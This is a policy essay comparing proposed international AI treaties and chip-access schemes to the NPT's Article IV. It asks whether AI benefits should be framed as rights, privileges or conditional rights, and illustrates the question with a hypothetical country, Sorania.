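Researchers have proposed several bodies to check how countries use advanced AI, much as the IAEA checks how they use uranium. Countries that passed the checks would keep or gain access to chips, markets or other benefits. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but negotiators who wanted a quick agreement would have them to work from.

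*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries, and that certified countries should restrict trade with the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews such ideas and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty".

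Only Scher and colleagues wrote treaty articles, and none of those articles resembles Article IV. The other three proposals are outlines, and where they mention access to AI, it is an incentive to join.

| Proposal | What a state gets | Right or reward? | Who judges compliance | What a state in breach loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Use of AI chips under supervision, and easier trade in chips with other members | Reserved for members, with no right to AI | A council of the United States and China, which could add members | Its AI hardware. It could also face sanctions and, as a last resort, attack. |
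| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import the most advanced chips in quantity | Reward for compliance | An international AI agency monitors. Exporting states seem to have the last word. | New chips, until it complies again |
| Trager's certification scheme | Trade in AI products with certified countries | Reward for certification | An international AI organisation | That trade |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Oversight of other countries' most powerful models, and perhaps shared resources | Incentive to join | A network of AI safety institutes | Permission to continue developing a particular model |

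### A treaty that reserves AI chips for members

Scher and colleagues copied the NPT's withdrawal clause almost word for word, though with a longer notice period. In their commentary, they cite the treaty's preamble, Article I and Article III as precedents but do not discuss Article IV.

The draft comes closest to promising benefits in its preamble, where the parties are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. This is weaker than the NPT's preamble, in which the parties affirm the principle that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all of them. The draft's articles mention a state's rights to defend itself and to withdraw, but no right to AI. Yet Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that states that leave "forgo the right to AI infrastructure", which implies that members have such a right.

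The draft would leave members some liberties, similar to the freedom to use nuclear energy under the first paragraph of Article IV. Members could carry out training runs, the computations that create or improve AI models, without approval if they used no more than 10²² arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and larger ones would be banned, with a few exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged".

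The liberties are fairly narrow. Suppose a university in a developing country owns 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $6 million in 2025. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 of these chips, so the university would have to declare its chips and accept inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so 200 would take about 14 hours. For any training run above 10²² operations, the university would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. Most people use AI by running existing models, which the university could still do under monitoring.

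The draft makes it easier to sell chips than the machines that make them. Sales of chips between members carry a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which considers whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Nuclear suppliers make a similar distinction between reactors and enrichment plants, but it does not appear in the NPT. Stating the distinction in the treaty is fairer to buyers, because a country that objects can say so before it signs.

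The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues leave its eventual membership to negotiation. If one party accuses another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then find a violation, order the accused state to give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. It decides by consensus, and the draft doesn't exclude an accused member from the decision, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

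The Council could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. If developing countries won a clause on peaceful AI during the negotiations, two governments could later delete it. The NPT is almost impossible to amend, which has frustrated those who wanted to change Article IV but has also protected it.

Under the draft, a member must switch off its chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing, even if it has broken no rule. The IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a reactor when its inspectors are in doubt. The draft also avoids the NPT's disputes about intent by requiring the other parties to assume that a state wants superintelligence if it develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation. The state has no way to rebut that assumption under the draft.

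As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that another state was working towards superintelligence could sabotage or bomb that state's AI facilities. The Council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, which is unlikely to reassure governments that consider those strikes unlawful.

A state that left the agreement would have twelve months to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. The NPT has no similar requirement for states that withdraw.

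Scher and colleagues have a serious answer to complaints about these terms. They think superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and if so, no country can have a right to impose that risk on the others. Their central ban is also more equal than the NPT's, because the United States and China would give up large training runs like everyone else, whereas the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons. The agreement is unequal in who runs the system, but Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without those two countries.

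Their description of the ability to make and possess chips as "a positive incentive to join" is harder to accept, because countries can already buy AI chips, subject to exporters' controls. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by asking whether a proposal would leave someone better or worse off than the normal course of events. By that test, the draft is mostly a threat to non-members, since they would lose chips they could otherwise have had. The threat may be justified if the danger from AI is real. But a government that lost chips it had bought would have a stronger claim to have been wronged than one that lost a subsidy.

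Scher and colleagues describe something closer to a gift only in an appendix, where they imagine how the world might reach such a treaty in stages. At one stage, countries pool resources so that those without AI programmes of their own can still benefit.

### Chips in return for compliance

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both set safeguards and monitor compliance with them, and promote research, access and benefit sharing. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, which would reinforce the agency, participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not been "determined to be compliant" with the agency's safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could be reassessed.

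The agency's second task states a purpose of the agency, which is weaker than a right for its members. Belfield describes access to chips as a "carrot-and-stick". In discussing domestic regulation, he writes that a company that refused oversight would not be allowed the "privilege" of accumulating chips, and he applies much the same reasoning to states.

Belfield is less clear about who makes the final decision. The agency would monitor compliance, but the participating states would reassess a country that had corrected its violations. If they had to follow the agency's findings, the arrangement would resemble what the Non-Aligned group wants for nuclear trade. If they could overrule the agency, it would be closer to Ford's view that suppliers should judge for themselves. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, so many buyers might doubt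 its neutrality in any case.

Belfield bases the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which he describes as restricting exports to states that have not been found compliant with IAEA safeguards. The article is narrower, since it requires safeguards on the exported material and whatever the exported equipment produces, but does not require the buyer to have been found compliant. His rule is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement for full-scope safeguards. Article III also requires safeguards to respect Article IV, and his outline has no equivalent requirement.

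The omission is understandable, because suppliers who can impose a rule without the buyers' signatures have little reason to offer the buyers a right. Belfield points out that the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the plan needs the active participation of only a small group. The drafters of the NPT, by contrast, needed countries such as Italy, Mexico and Nigeria to sign, and those countries used their leverage to strengthen Article IV.

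Belfield acknowledges that critics might accuse his plan, like the NPT, of unfairly dividing countries into those that may hold a dangerous technology and those that may not. He expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their imports. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that his agreement would at least show states how to get the restrictions lifted. This is a good reply for a country that is cut off today, but a weaker one for a country that can already buy the chips and would now have to qualify for them.

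The sanction would be narrow at first. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so a state in breach could still buy phones, laptops and ordinary servers. It could also keep the AI chips it had, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years or even months.

The sanction would be much harsher if chips needed regular digital permission to keep working, and slowed down or stopped without it. Belfield discusses such chips, mainly as a protection against smuggling. But a supplier could also disable chips it had legally sold by withholding permission, and a hospital that used the same chips as a suspect laboratory might lose them too.

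### Trade with certified countries

Trager and colleagues emphasise markets more. Their International AI Organisation would certify whole countries based on how well they enforced international standards on their own developers. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a certified country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. One model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

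The benefit is permission to trade, which states would earn by meeting the standards. But many countries already have trade rights, because members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods and generally not to ban them, with exceptions for purposes such as security and public health. An uncertified member could therefore complain that it had lost a legal right, even if the AI agreement never called trade a "right". The countries restricting its trade would need to show that an exception applied.

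Trager and colleagues left open what kind of body would issue the certificates. It could be part of the United Nations, an independent organisation of governments or even a non-governmental organisation. Developing countries would presumably have the most influence in a United Nations body.

### Pausing a model instead of penalising a country

Under the conditional AI safety treaty, developers would need approval to use more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

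A pause would stop one project, but hospitals and ministries in the same country could keep using the AI they already had, so the treaty would largely avoid taking benefits from a whole population. A pause also isn't really a punishment, because a developer might follow every rule and still build something too dangerous to continue.

The same feature gives most developing countries little reason to join. A country with no company near the threshold has no project to pause, but it also gains little beyond the assurance that others are being careful. The paper therefore includes shared resources as an incentive. It acknowledges that global inequality is important but explicitly leaves it out of scope, so one would not expect it to treat AI as something poorer countries are owed.

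The judges would come mostly from richer countries. The paper lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and notes that China had no official national institute. Researchers it cites suggest regional institutes for countries that lack their own. The same researchers expect that for the most sensitive tests, an institute might be able to examine only models developed in its own jurisdiction, and others would have to accept its results. In that case, the countries with the most powerful AI companies would be judging those companies' models themselves.

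### How motives affect the wording

These proposals offer benefits mainly to get states to accept rules. In their GovAI report, which divides benefit sharing into resources, access and money, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues start instead with the benefits and ask why anyone would share them. They define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate" international access to AI's benefits. This definition puts no duty on anyone, so it allows for very different motives.

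One reason for a leading state to share AI is to win support for safety rules. Every country may gain if all follow common standards, but each may gain more by ignoring them while the others comply. A leading state can change that incentive by sharing AI only with countries that take part. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. A state with this motive will want to attach conditions, because a country that received the benefit anyway would have no extra reason to accept the rules.

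Others want to share AI so that poorer countries can develop and regulate technology for themselves, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. This goal does use the language of rights, and they expect UN-led efforts to draw on the right to self-determination, as affirmed in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. If a country has a right to control its own technology, a supplier can hardly insist that it use only the supplier's cloud service or promise not to develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn against both conditions. They also warn that a leading state might break its promise once the recipient depends on it, so they want mechanisms to hold suppliers to their commitments.

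A third group hopes to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI might help them through better services or faster growth. A donor with this aim doesn't need to call the help a right, but would be reluctant to cut it off as a penalty, since the people who lost it would seldom be the ones who broke the rules.

Proposals that share benefits to win signatures therefore tend to attach conditions, while those that share them as a matter of justice tend to create entitlements. But a leading state might choose binding language, even something close to a right, out of self-interest. Suppose it offers other states a share of its gains if they give up risky AI programmes. They will hesitate if it can withdraw the share at will, because by then they may be too far behind to restart. Dennis and colleagues note that the promise has to be credible to work. The leading state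 would also have to be careful about what it shared, since some models of AI competition suggest that giving technology to a country that is behind can tempt it back into the race.

A state can also have a self-interested reason to share without conditions. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. China has no special right to the data, but withholding it could endanger American satellites as well. Dennis and colleagues think AI for cyber defence or for detecting disease outbreaks might be shared for similar reasons. Suspending such help would be a poor penalty because it would hurt the state imposing it.

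A real agreement would probably combine several of these motives, and negotiators might write separate text for each. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes two proposals for a framework convention, a broad treaty that countries fill in later with more detailed protocols. In one, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend using market access and benefit sharing to encourage countries to take part. In the other, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues make "realizing and sharing global benefits" an aim in its own right, alongside reducing risks and making legitimate decisions.

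With separate protocols, negotiators could decide whether a state that breaches the protocol on dangerous AI keeps its benefits under the protocol on development or loses some of them until it complies. The NPT's drafters put peaceful technology and the weapons ban in one treaty and did not specify which benefits, if any, a state would lose for breaching the ban.

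## Would calling AI benefits rights make suspending them illegitimate?

Most of the agreements that researchers have proposed offer AI as a reward, so they do not have to explain how anyone could suspend a right. Governments without advanced AI will probably ask for firmer wording, as Italy and Nigeria did during the NPT negotiations. The worry about granting it is that the agreement would lose its most obvious penalty. The argument has four steps:

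1. If an agreement calls AI benefits a right, the other parties owe those benefits to every member.
2. Nobody may withhold what they owe as a penalty.
3. Suspending the benefits therefore wrongs the suspended state.
4. Other governments will see the suspension as a wrong and resist it.

The last step is a prediction about governments. It could come true even if the reasoning before it is bad, because governments can resent a penalty even if it wrongs nobody.

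### What would the other parties owe?

An AI treaty could copy the first paragraph of Article IV and recognise an inalienable right to develop AI for peaceful purposes. This right would be a liberty, so a supplier could stop selling chips to a member without violating it. If the treaty instead guaranteed every member a fixed amount of computing time each year, the suppliers would owe that amount, and a member that received less could complain of a breach whether or not the treaty used the word "right".

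The language of rights therefore promises less than plainer wording, but gives a disappointed government more to quote. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) invokes the recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, then recommends open models, multilingual datasets and credits for computing time. These proposals are sensible, but they were meant for a summit in India, and no country could have claimed them as something it was owed.

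A right to AI benefits could be conditional, like the right in Article IV. If an AI agreement made inspection a condition of access, suppliers would owe nothing to a state that kept inspectors out. The case is harder when a state denies having broken the condition.

### Ending a benefit that someone is entitled to

American courts have dealt with that situation in welfare law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) involved twenty New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. Officials stopped paying one of them, Juan DeJesus, because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs.

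In New York City, if a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that a recipient no longer qualified, the supervisor sent a letter with the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and could send in a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear in person before an independent hearing officer and question the witnesses only after that. Recipients who won received the payments they had missed.

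The Court held, by five votes to three, that this was not enough. People who qualified for welfare were entitled to it by law, and officials could not avoid the issue by calling it a privilege. The city could still end payments, but it had to hold a hearing first. The recipient had to be told the reasons and allowed to speak to the decision-maker and question hostile witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have made the original decision and had to give reasons for the ruling. The hearing could be informal, and the city did not have to provide a lawyer.

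The hearing had to come first because a family that wrongly loses its welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits for an appeal, whereas a company that wrongly loses a government contract can usually survive until then. The Court also accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as when they seize food that is unfit to eat.

The case is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody may withhold what they owe as a penalty. A more defensible claim is that they may withhold it only if they show, by a fair procedure, that they have grounds to. DeJesus lost his payments for refusing to do what officials required, which is close to what a state would face if it refused an inspection, even though a sceptic could say that the welfare officials were checking eligibility and not punishing anyone.

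Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and would seldom get the money back. He also predicted that officials would investigate applicants more thoroughly before paying them anything, so some needy people would never receive help. This objection applies well to AI, because a supplier that can't cut off a member quickly may offer less, or offer benefits only to countries it already trusts.

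In 1976 the Court relaxed the rule for disability benefits, allowing officials to stop payments before a full hearing, partly because those recipients were less likely to be destitute and partly because the decisions relied on medical records. By the same reasoning, AI suppliers could quickly hold back a shipment of new chips but would need to take more care before switching off a system that hospitals use every day.

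Congress evidently thought the word "entitled" mattered. In 1996 it replaced the main federal programme in the case and stated in the new law that nobody was entitled to assistance under it. But in 2001 a Colorado appeals court held that officials still owed a fair procedure to families whose payments they had cut, because the state's rules fixed who qualified. If the court's reasoning is the right guide, a treaty that lists exactly who qualifies for AI benefits will create much the same expectations whatever it calls the benefits.

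*Goldberg* shows that an entitlement and a power to suspend it are compatible in law, but not that powerful suppliers would respect the procedure. New York obeyed when the Supreme Court ordered it to hold hearings, but no court could make the United States or China restore another country's access to AI.

### Would other governments resist?

The votes on Iran already suggest that developing countries will accept some penalties that touch a right. The suspension of IAEA aid to Iran is a closer parallel to suspending AI benefits, because the penalty was the loss of a benefit. In December 2006 the Security Council limited the agency's technical help for Iran mainly to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The following March the IAEA Board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 projects there by consensus, so none of the Board's developing members blocked the decision. The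 humanitarian exemptions probably made consensus easier to reach.

Goodman observes that complaints about sanctions usually concern their economic and humanitarian effects, or the fact that one country imposed them alone, and not the limits they place on nuclear cooperation. A country can lose access to centrifuges without most of its citizens noticing, but if banks, schools and factories come to depend on AI, cutting off access would itself be an economic sanction and would give governments the same grounds for complaint.

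No published experiment appears to have described the same benefit to some people as a right and to others as a privilege, then asked whether a state that broke the rules could fairly lose it. Several studies come close enough to be useful.

*In defense of international sanctions*, by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, reports a March 2023 survey of 2,000 people in Hungary and 2,000 in Poland, and the same experiment in Bulgaria. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary European Union plans to suspend funding for their own country, which varied in the accusation, the procedure and the size of the cut. This resembles a suspension of AI benefits because the respondents' own country would lose the money. Even so, 43 per cent of respondents in Poland and 46 per cent in Hungary rated the plans on the favourable side of the scale.

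Hungarians and Poles were clearly more willing to accept a cut if their government was accused of undermining the courts than if it was accused of misusing EU money or discriminating against gay and transgender people. A right to appeal to the European Court of Justice made the cut somewhat more acceptable in Poland, but procedure had little effect in Hungary or Bulgaria. Blauberger and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that procedural guarantees significantly raise support.

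In another experiment in Poland, telling people how fair or unfair the process was did not significantly change their opinion of the sanctions, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *When the rule of law is at stake many people support sanctions*. Frye (2019), in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, found in two surveys that Russians reacted more strongly to the reason for sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves.

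These results count against the idea that a good hearing will win over the public of a penalised country. They suggest that the grounds for a suspension may matter more, or at least that people notice them more. But a suspension depends mainly on other governments continuing to enforce it. Their diplomats may one day face the same procedure, so they have more reason to care about it than people answering an online survey.

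In *Preferences for Rights*, Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024) told bystanders that a lottery had given something useful to one of two poor people in Memphis, Tennessee. Unless the bystander paid to prevent it, the researchers would run the lottery again and might give the prize to the other person. Neither person knew who had won, so neither would feel a loss. When the prize was health care or a lawyer, which Americans often describe as rights, 53 per cent of bystanders paid to keep the first result, compared with 46 per cent when it was a bus ticket or a gym membership.

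The difference fits the worry that people object more to taking away what they regard as a right. But it is small, and the experiment varied the prize, not whether it was called a right. Nearly half the participants also paid to stop the researchers from reassigning a bus ticket or gym membership. People seem to dislike taking back almost anything once it has been given, so calling a benefit a privilege may not make it much easier to withdraw.

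The best support for this worry comes from a 2010 online survey of 1,418 Iranians. Fourteen per cent thought that their country should not give up nuclear energy however great the benefits. For this group, adding $40 billion in aid or a threat of further sanctions made a deal slightly less acceptable. The other respondents did not react this way. Iran's leaders had called nuclear energy an inalienable right for years, which may have helped make it non-negotiable for some people. The 14 per cent also tended to be more religious and more nationalistic, so they may instead have supported the government for other reasons and adopted its position on nuclear energy.

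### When benefits look like patronage

Suspending a benefit can provoke resentment even if the supplier never called it a right. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help Egypt pay for a dam at Aswan. They withdrew the offer the following July, after Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc and recognised communist China. Egypt had no right to the money, but a week after the withdrawal its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal and said the canal's revenue would pay for the dam. The Soviet Union later financed much of the work.

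Rwanda had a smaller dispute of the same kind. An American law lets the president decide which African countries may export to the United States duty-free. American exporters complained when Rwanda raised its tariffs on second-hand clothes, and in 2018 President Trump responded to the increase by suspending this benefit for Rwandan clothing. Rwanda kept the higher tariffs. The suspension was lawful, but another African government would be hard to persuade that it had enforced a common rule.

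The case for privileges is still serious. Suppliers can act before a dangerous project is finished, and they may be more generous if they know they can stop. Poor countries might prefer a large benefit that suppliers can withdraw to a small one guaranteed by treaty. Many privileges also end without a crisis, and Egypt's reaction in 1956 had much to do with its recent history under British control.

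But a supplier of AI would be offering privileges during a rivalry between the United States and China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid as a way for states to compete for influence, and expect countries to come under more pressure as they choose allies and suppliers. Clare and colleagues note that leading states may regard other countries' dependence on them as an advantage. A recipient that knows this will suspect a political motive whenever its supplier cuts it off, even when the recipient has broken the rules.

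Discretion also makes a decision not to suspend a country political. If two countries hide data centres and the supplier penalises only the one it has a trade dispute with, the penalty will look like part of that dispute. Under a fixed rule, the supplier would at least have to explain why it treated the other country differently.

Suspicion could prevent an agreement. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most countries will reject binding rules on AI if the countries that already have it appear to be "pulling up the ladder". He thinks an AI version of the Article IV bargain would need access that is "real, funded, and early", because many in the Global South believe that the original underdelivered. As an advocate of such access, he could be expected to consider it essential, but it is hard to see why a government would accept permanent inspections in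 return for something its supplier could cancel next year.

### How AI differs from nuclear energy

Nuclear energy is an imperfect guide to these choices because AI is harder to define, count and take back, and these differences don't all support the same wording.

Governments can at least argue about a level of enrichment for uranium, but they don't yet agree on what to measure for AI. Stauffacher would apply binding rules to systems trained with 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations if they also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Scher and colleagues would ban most training above 10²⁴ operations, so their treaty could prohibit a run a hundred times too small for Stauffacher's rules to cover. Purpose doesn't separate safe uses from dangerous ones either, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for a thief.

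Without an agreed definition of peaceful AI, an unqualified right to it would be even harder to limit than the right in Article IV. But this vagueness would also make it easier for a supplier to call an inconvenient customer dangerous. Both problems would be smaller if the agreement listed forbidden acts, such as running an undeclared data centre, and referred as little as possible to peaceful intent.

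AI inspectors would also have no material like uranium to account for. They could count a thousand chips on Monday and find them all still there on Friday, even if the chips had been used all week for a forbidden training run. Special monitoring equipment might reveal this, but nobody has run such a system across many countries. Suppliers therefore have good reason to suspend benefits before they have proof, but doing so would also penalise innocent states more often, so a prompt hearing is more important than it is for nuclear material. *Goldberg* allows officials to act first to prevent harm and hear the other side soon afterwards.

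Private companies own most of the leading models. A government can promise to license exports, but it can't hand over a company's model unless it buys access or passes a law to compel the company. Promising a right to particular models is therefore risky. Private ownership is also a reason not to leave access to each supplier's discretion, because when a company stops serving a poor country, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was losing money, feared a lawsuit or was doing its government a favour. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that low expected profits and regulatory risk already discourage companies from investing in these countries. An agreement could deal with both problems by promising a type of service rather than particular models, and by making the supplying government responsible for finding a replacement if a company withdraws.

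A supplier can stop sending reactor fuel, and under some contracts can ask for it back, but it can't recall a downloaded model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends a commitment to open models, which would therefore create a nearly irrevocable benefit, whether or not a treaty called it a right. A state that still had good open models would have less reason to complain about a suspension, but also less reason to comply. Suppliers may respond by releasing only weaker models.

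The last difference is how quickly a cutoff can harm ordinary users. A power reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel inside it, so a country that loses its fuel supplier has time to negotiate. A hospital that relies on a model in another country can lose access in seconds. Stauffacher, citing his own foundation's analysis, describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. A supplier that cut off a whole country could do similar damage without using force.

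This is a strong reason to exempt essential services from any suspension. But a dishonest government could use such an exemption to present a forbidden project as a hospital service. The risk is easier to manage if the supplier runs the medical system itself and hospitals send it only scans and questions, because the government then never holds the chips or the model.

### One accusation under three clauses

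Sorania is an invented country with 12 million people and no chip industry. It has joined an AI agreement that requires members to declare every large data centre. Two bigger members supply it with chips each year and let it use advanced models on their servers. Sorania's hospitals use one of these models to read scans. In March a neighbour publishes satellite pictures of new power lines and cooling equipment at a disused mine, and accuses Sorania of hiding a data centre there. Sorania replies that the site holds a bank's backup servers and is too small to need declaring.

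What happens next depends on how the agreement words the benefits. One version follows Article IV:

> Every party has an inalienable right to develop and use AI for peaceful purposes. All parties shall help one another to exercise this right as fully as possible.

Another leaves everything to the suppliers:

> A supplying party may offer AI resources to other parties on terms of its own choosing, and may withdraw them at any time.

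A longer version makes the benefits a conditional right:

> Every party that accepts inspection is entitled to the AI resources listed in the annex. The members' council may suspend them only by a two-thirds vote, and only if the independent inspectorate finds that the party has hidden a data centre, run a forbidden computation or refused an inspection. The inspectorate shall first show the party its evidence and hear the party's answer. It may hold back new chips for up to 60 days while it investigates. Medical and emergency services shall continue throughout. Suspended resources shall be restored within 14 days after the inspectorate confirms that the party has corrected the breach.

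| | Inalienable right | Discretionary privilege | Conditional right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act against Sorania? | Nobody for the members as a whole. Each supplier can refuse its own sales. | Either supplier | The inspectorate can hold back chips. Only the council can suspend the rest. |
| When? | Whenever a supplier decides that the mine is not peaceful | The day the pictures appear | Chips at once. The rest only after a hearing, a finding and a vote. |
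| What happens to the hospitals? | It depends on the supplier | They may lose their scan reader with everything else | They keep it |
| How does it end? | The clause provides no way | When the supplier chooses | Within 14 days of a confirmed correction |

Under the inalienable right, one supplier might stop its sales while the other continued. Sorania would say it had lost a treaty right because of an accusation. The supplier would reply that the mine isn't peaceful, or that it never promised any particular chips. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the clause doesn't define "peaceful" or specify who decides. If Sorania really was hiding a data centre, it could go on collecting benefits from the other supplier. Adding grounds and a procedure for suspension would solve these problems, but deleting "inalienable" would not. The word could stay, since a state may temporarily lose the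 use of a right that it can't trade away.

The privilege would work much faster, and if the mine held a dangerous project, those weeks could matter a great deal. But if Sorania opened the mine and inspectors found only the bank's servers, its supplier could still refuse to restore access, or ask for a favourable vote at the United Nations first. The supplier would not have breached any agreement, but Sorania would accuse it of blackmail, and other recipients might start looking for a second supplier.

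Under the conditional right, the inspectorate would hold back the next chips, show Sorania the pictures and ask to visit the mine. If the inspectors found the bank's servers, the accusation would have failed and the chips would arrive up to two months late. If they found 20,000 undeclared AI chips, the council could suspend Sorania's access to advanced models and further chips, but not to the scan reader. If Sorania kept the inspectors out, the refusal would be grounds for suspension, even without proof of what was in the mine.

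Sorania could still raise some fair objections. The neighbour might have better evidence than the pictures, from a spy it won't identify, and Sorania can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. The inspectorate could use such a tip to decide where to look, but it should base its finding on what its inspectors see themselves. Requiring a finding limits when the council may act, but a third of the council could still protect a guilty friend, or two-thirds could punish an unpopular state for a minor mistake.

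Suppliers would worry more about the automatic restoration. Sorania could train a forbidden model in the mine, admit everything, declare the site and have its benefits back within weeks. It might also have kept a copy of the model on a disk that fits in a drawer. Inspectors can confirm that Sorania has opened a data centre to them, but not that it has deleted every copy. The council could require a longer period of monitoring after a serious breach, as long as the agreement fixed the length in advance. An open-ended period would repeat the problem with "international confidence" in Iran's case, where the states that imposed the penalty also judged when to end it.

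None of this would penalise the suppliers. If one of them hid a data centre of its own, the council could vote to suspend its benefits, but it receives none. Sorania could reasonably object that the members had written a fair procedure for punishing countries like itself but no penalty for the two countries most able to build something dangerous.
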